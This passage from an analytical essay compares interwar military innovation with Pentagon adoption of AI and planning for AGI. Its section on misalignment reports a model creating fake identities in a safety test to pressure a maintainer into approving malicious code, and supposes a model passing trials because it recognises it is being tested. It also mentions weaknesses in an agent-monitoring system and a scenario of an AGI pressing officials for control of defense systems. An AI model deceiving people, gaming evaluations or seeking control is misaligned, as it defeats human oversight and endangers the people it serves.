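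Singer also warned against settling too early on the first version of something new, as the British did with their early carriers. The January strategy handles this danger quite well. Its frequent model updates and modular systems should keep the Pentagon from getting stuck with the AI of 2026.

*How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023) draws only on American carriers. Daniels infers that the Pentagon should design its AI experiments around a specific opponent, China, and make them as realistic as possible. He warns that war games will mislead the people who run them if they assume AI will perform consistently. He adds that the analogy is limited because AI has far more uses than a carrier and private companies lead its development.

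Daniels's advice about trials fits the wider comparison well, but his account of Japan is less reliable. He writes that the Japanese navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience and missed the carrier's value, yet it was the first navy to mass six carriers under one command. Singer and Daniels looked mainly for ways to help a new technology succeed, and they offer little help in recognizing when a service is adopting one too fast.

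### The interwar signs applied to the Pentagon

The table applies five of the features from the comparison of interwar cases to what the Pentagon has made public.

| Feature | Adopting present AI | Planning for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problem | partly | no |
| Trials that could embarrass the sponsors | partly | none public |
| Careers for specialists | partly | no |
| Outside scientists and industry | yes | unclear |
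| Older methods kept | yes, so far | yes |

Finding targets faster is a specific problem, and several of the seven projects also address specific problems. But Hegseth also wants AI in every part of the armed forces "from front to back", which recalls Fuller's promise of one tank force for every task. No official scenarios for AGI are public, though Harrigan's amendment would require some.

Trials are the weakest point, although the strategy promises continuous experiments in the field and treats failure as a way to learn. It also requires budget officials to review any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI, and they may adjust its funding. This gives commanders a reason not to run the same exercise with and without AI, which would be the simplest way to find out whether AI helps. The strategy bases future funding largely on each system's effect on missions and on how much people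 use it, but use can rise because a superior ordered it.

The pace makes proper testing harder. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most secret networks to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its testing to match. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would have to finish an evaluation about every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so those rates are a poor guide to current models. Their broader point still holds, since a test of one model may not apply to its replacement.

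Section 1533 of Congress's FY2026 NDAA ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight") requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028, but many of them will have been in use for years by then. Steckler recommends modernizing the tests instead of removing them, partly because soldiers won't rely on software they don't trust. The Pentagon most resembles the British tank enthusiasts in its timing, since they also moved ahead before anyone had tested tanks properly against guns. Stanley's claim that the Iran campaign settled whether AI works is much like their generous reading of the exercises on Salisbury Plain.

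There are modest signs that military careers are changing in response to AI. Each service now has an officer in charge of integrating AI, and in October the US Naval Academy announced a school for super intelligence, information warfare and robotics, according to Soldier Systems (2026). These steps will produce specialists, but Danzig's complaint was about generals and admirals. Nobody seems to have a career in preparing for AGI. Harrigan's amendment would set standards for staff who do that work and send them to AI laboratories for at least 90 days.

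Defense institutions have to work with outside scientists because private companies build the models. That relationship has been tense, and the Pentagon brought in more suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon's steering committee on AGI consists almost entirely of officials with other demanding jobs. Hegseth can add people from innovation centers, but the law does not require an independent scientist on the committee. By contrast, the committee that took up radar in 1935 was made up of scientists, including its chairman.

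The Pentagon's approach to AGI looks more like that of the US Army in the 1920s, which set up small mechanized forces and then let them lapse. The steering committee could also lapse when its legal basis expires in 2027. Starting late would do less harm if AGI were still far off or if there were plenty of warning before it arrived, but the Pentagon has not published an estimate of how far off AGI is or how much warning to expect.

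Hegseth's call to "put aside legacy approaches to combat" sounds like something Liddell Hart might have written. But the Pentagon does not face the shrinking resources that, in Kuo's theory, helped push the British army to gamble on tanks. The Senate committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for 2027, with extra money for munitions, ships and missile defense, and called this the largest annual discretionary spending on national defense in American history, after adjusting for inflation.

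The Pentagon could still lose older skills without cutting any units, as the British army did when it neglected combined-arms training. An intelligence analyst who spends a few years approving Maven's suggestions may get little practice finding and checking targets without it, and the school strike shows how much can depend on that skill.

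## Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

The interwar record is a fair guide to targeting software because the software does one known job, as a tank or a radar station did. Intelligence analysts who had stopped checking targets could probably relearn that skill, just as British gunners relearned how to mass their fire in the summer of 1942. The record is a weaker guide to AGI, which would do most kinds of intellectual work, would probably belong to a private company and might not do what its owners wanted.

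### Electricity as the closer parallel

Tanks, carriers and radar each had a mission that a military service could test. At Biggin Hill, for example, the RAF could count how often the fighters intercepted the bombers. Nobody can run an equivalent test of AI as a whole, because it has no single mission.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that AI is more like electricity than like an aircraft carrier. They call AI and electricity "general purpose technologies", which keep improving for a long time, have many different uses, and need other inventions to deliver most of their benefits. Aircraft engines have too few uses to qualify.

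In this theory, a general purpose technology makes many military tasks somewhat easier and also makes the whole economy better at producing weapons. Both effects come slowly, because so much else has to change first. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new layout. Electric motors went from under 5 percent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919, but electricity didn't have its full effect on productivity until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

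Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The Daventry test came 47 years after Heinrich Hertz discovered, in 1888, that radio waves reflect off objects. Even experts foresaw little of radio's military use. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor who did as much as anyone to electrify the US fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

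Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military can exploit such a technology only if its country has a strong civilian industry in it. Before 1914, Russia's best submarines matched foreign ones, but the country had no leading electrical companies. One of the two Russian armies at Tannenberg in August 1914 had 25 telephones, and the Germans learned its plans from its unprotected messages. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one country, and part of the difference may be between the navy, which had the submarines, and the army, which had the telephones.

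If AI is like electricity, its military effects will be broader than those of the tank, slower to arrive and harder to predict. In that case, the Pentagon's wish to put AI in every part of the armed forces looks more sensible than Fuller's promise of one tank force for every task. But electricity reached the armed forces through particular devices, including radar. The interwar lessons about trials therefore still apply to each use of AI, such as finding targets or flying drones, even if they can't be used to predict the combined effect of all the uses.

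Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and calculate that, on electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The delay could be shorter for AGI. Electricity's effects were delayed partly because people had to design motors and train electricians, and AGI could do much of the equivalent work itself. But AGI could not make a captain accept less authority, so some delay would probably remain.

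### Private companies and the Anthropic ruling

Interwar navies set the specifications for their carriers, owned them and could inspect every part of them. The Washington treaty also let governments limit how many carriers their rivals built. AI companies develop models mainly for civilian customers and usually have stronger models than the ones they have released. A defense ministry can't examine those models without the company's help, and it has little influence over how fast they improve.

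The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on two legal grounds, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

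In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of defense "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse predicted a rehearing, noting that the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

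The Pentagon reasonably objects to a supplier deciding which lawful missions its product may serve. No shipyard told the US Navy where it could send the carrier Saratoga. Anthropic can reply that it knows the weaknesses of its models better than its customers do. Whoever wins the dispute, the designation only lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, not study Anthropic's newest models or slow their development.

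Interwar armed services also depended on private firms, which could refuse to work with them. Telefunken turned down the German navy's radar work in 1933, and the navy found another supplier, GEMA. The Pentagon has likewise found other suppliers. Governments could also require AI companies by law to give them more access, but the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Part of the difference therefore comes from policy, which a government could change.

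An outside team can learn a lot if a company lets it in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A ministry that relies on such access can easily be too confident or too skeptical, and may be unable to tell which.

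### AI research at double speed

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main benchmark index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

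These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Success on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. In a second METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

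The interwar services had about twenty years to learn. If AI research stays at double speed, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old pace. If the speed doubles again each year, to four and then eight times the old pace, they will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment in much the same way, because METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. However, a trend can slow without an obvious bottleneck, and this one is based on about a year of data.

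Career reform is too slow for any of these timetables. An officer who joins in 2026 will probably not become an admiral or general before about 2050. The US Navy's shortcut of the 1920s is more useful. The Navy gave experienced captains such as Reeves a short course in aviation, and today's senior officers could study AI in the same way.

Exercises that need only computers can keep up better. The US Navy tested its carriers in one large exercise a year, while a team could run software through thousands of simulated battles in a day. People still need time to interpret the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November,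 113 days later. At 1.9 times the old pace, that delay covers what used to be about seven months of progress.

Armed forces also can't buy and build equipment as fast as AI research advances. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz describes Replicator, a program for cheap autonomous drones that he helped lead at the Pentagon under President Biden. Officials had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to move about 0.05 percent of the defense budget into it. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defense editor, said the RAF did not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. So the gap between what AI can do and what a service understands may grow quickly, while the equipment in its units changes slowly. Software is the exception, since the Pentagon now aims to deploy new models within a month.

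### A weapon with aims of its own

A bad tank broke down or burned, and the army could see that and buy a different one. An AI model can be unreliable in the same way, by making mistakes. But a tank had no aims, whereas a misaligned model pursues something other than what its users intend, and it may do so very competently.

Misalignment is possible because engineers don't write a model's behavior rule by rule. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell everything it has learned by inspecting those numbers. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, describes AI as grown rather than crafted like a car. After a crash, mechanics can find a broken brake, but engineers can't point to the piece of code behind an AI system's bad decision.

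Bot Mutiny reports a case of such behavior. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

The US Navy could inspect Macon's damaged fin, and inspection did not change how the fin behaved. A misaligned model might do well in trials because it recognized that it was being tested. That would make trials less reliable, and trials were the feature most closely associated with sound judgment between the wars. A fault would also appear in every copy of the model at once. When Akron crashed, the navy still had Macon and its cruisers, but a service that used one model to run its networks, planning and supply might have no independent backup.

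A rough extension of the earlier formula shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability that adoption leads to a serious loss of control, and *H* the harm that would follow. Shifting is then the better choice only if

*p* > (*E* + *qH*) / (*E* + *L*).

With the earlier losses of 20 for a premature shift and 60 for a late one, the threshold was 25 percent. If *H* is 1,000 and *q* is 4 percent, the threshold rises to (20 + 40)/80, or 75 percent. But a country can also suffer from a rival's misaligned system, so *q* should count only the risk that the country's own adoption adds. If that added risk is 1 percent, the threshold is about 38 percent. A small chance of losing control can therefore outweigh a strong military case for haste, but holding back reduces that risk less if other countries go ahead.

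Armies have always depended on agents with aims of their own. Guderian disobeyed orders in 1940, and generals manage such people with limited authority, inspections and dismissal. Similar limits make sense for AI, but armies also benefit from officers who mostly share their country's aims, fear punishment and act slowly enough for others to notice. With AI, monitoring software can partly make up for the lack of these safeguards, although METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for watching its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use.

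### Cases that a war selected

Scholars study the years from 1919 to 1941 largely because a great war followed, in which the services found out how well their new weapons worked. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of 60 cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not mention electricity. Historians prefer to study weapons whose effects are visible in battle. This makes war look like the normal test of a new technology, but AGI might change the balance of power through economic growth, or do its worst damage in an accident.

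The verdicts also depend on when the war came. In 1934 Britain had no radar, Germany had no panzer divisions, and navies were still right to put battleships first. If war had broken out that year, Baldwin's remark about bombers would probably have seemed right about interception, and the British tank enthusiasts would have faced an enemy with far fewer anti-tank guns.

This selection has less effect on judgments about how a service reasoned. We can see that the British army failed to test its tanks properly against guns without knowing what happened at Gazala. But these cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often a new technology turns out to be decisive. A fairer set would include technologies that no war has fully tested, such as the hydrogen bomb, which has changed strategy without being used in battle.

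### Zweibelson's sudden AGI and Horowitz's gradual one

Zweibelson expects AGI within about a decade and thinks it will bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategy. He argues that once an AI system can do research as well as a doctoral student, its owner could run a thousand copies and use their discoveries to improve the system further. People would soon no longer understand it well enough to control it. He borrows the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of today's AI to the atomic bomb and AGI to the hydrogen bomb. A country without AGI would have no defense against an enemy that used it.

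Horowitz, whose theory of how innovations spread concerned money and organization, doubts that AGI will arrive at one clear moment and expects people to be arguing about its definition in 15 years. He also thinks it is a mistake to equate a technical breakthrough with government adoption. For example, American companies might lead the world in AI while China's armed forces put it to use sooner. He doubts that China would attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first, because China would have to believe that AGI was a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew exactly what to hit and when.

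METR's findings support the first step of Zweibelson's argument, since AI seems to be speeding up AI research. They don't show how quickly research becomes military power. Horowitz thinks that armed forces underestimate how fast AI will advance, but that they may be right about how long new equipment takes to design and build.

Zweibelson's article opens with a scenario in which an American AGI presses leaders for control of their defense systems, insisting that only it can stop China's AGI. Even an AGI that arrived suddenly might therefore need someone to give it access, and frightened officials might agree too quickly, much as the overstretched officers Kuo describes accepted radical proposals.

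The table shows how the main interwar inferences fare under each view.

| Inference from the interwar cases | If the effects are gradual | If AGI comes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Run trials that could embarrass the sponsors | holds | holds for present models, but a misaligned AGI might pass |
| Keep older methods until the new one has proved itself | holds | protects against a failure of one's own AI, not against a rival's AGI |
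| Put units that must work together under one authority | holds | holds only if it happens beforehand |
| Build careers for specialists | holds | too slow, except for retraining senior officers |
| Decide in advance what evidence would change the plan | holds | holds, and matters more |
| Start late and catch up | risky | fails |

The last row matters most for the United States, whose army started late with armor and still had time to catch up after 1940. If Horowitz is right, a service that starts late with AI might get a similar second chance, since its rivals also have to write doctrine, train people and build equipment. But the army's recovery is the most misleading example in the interwar record if Zweibelson is right, because it wrongly suggests that a service can start late with AI and still catch up.
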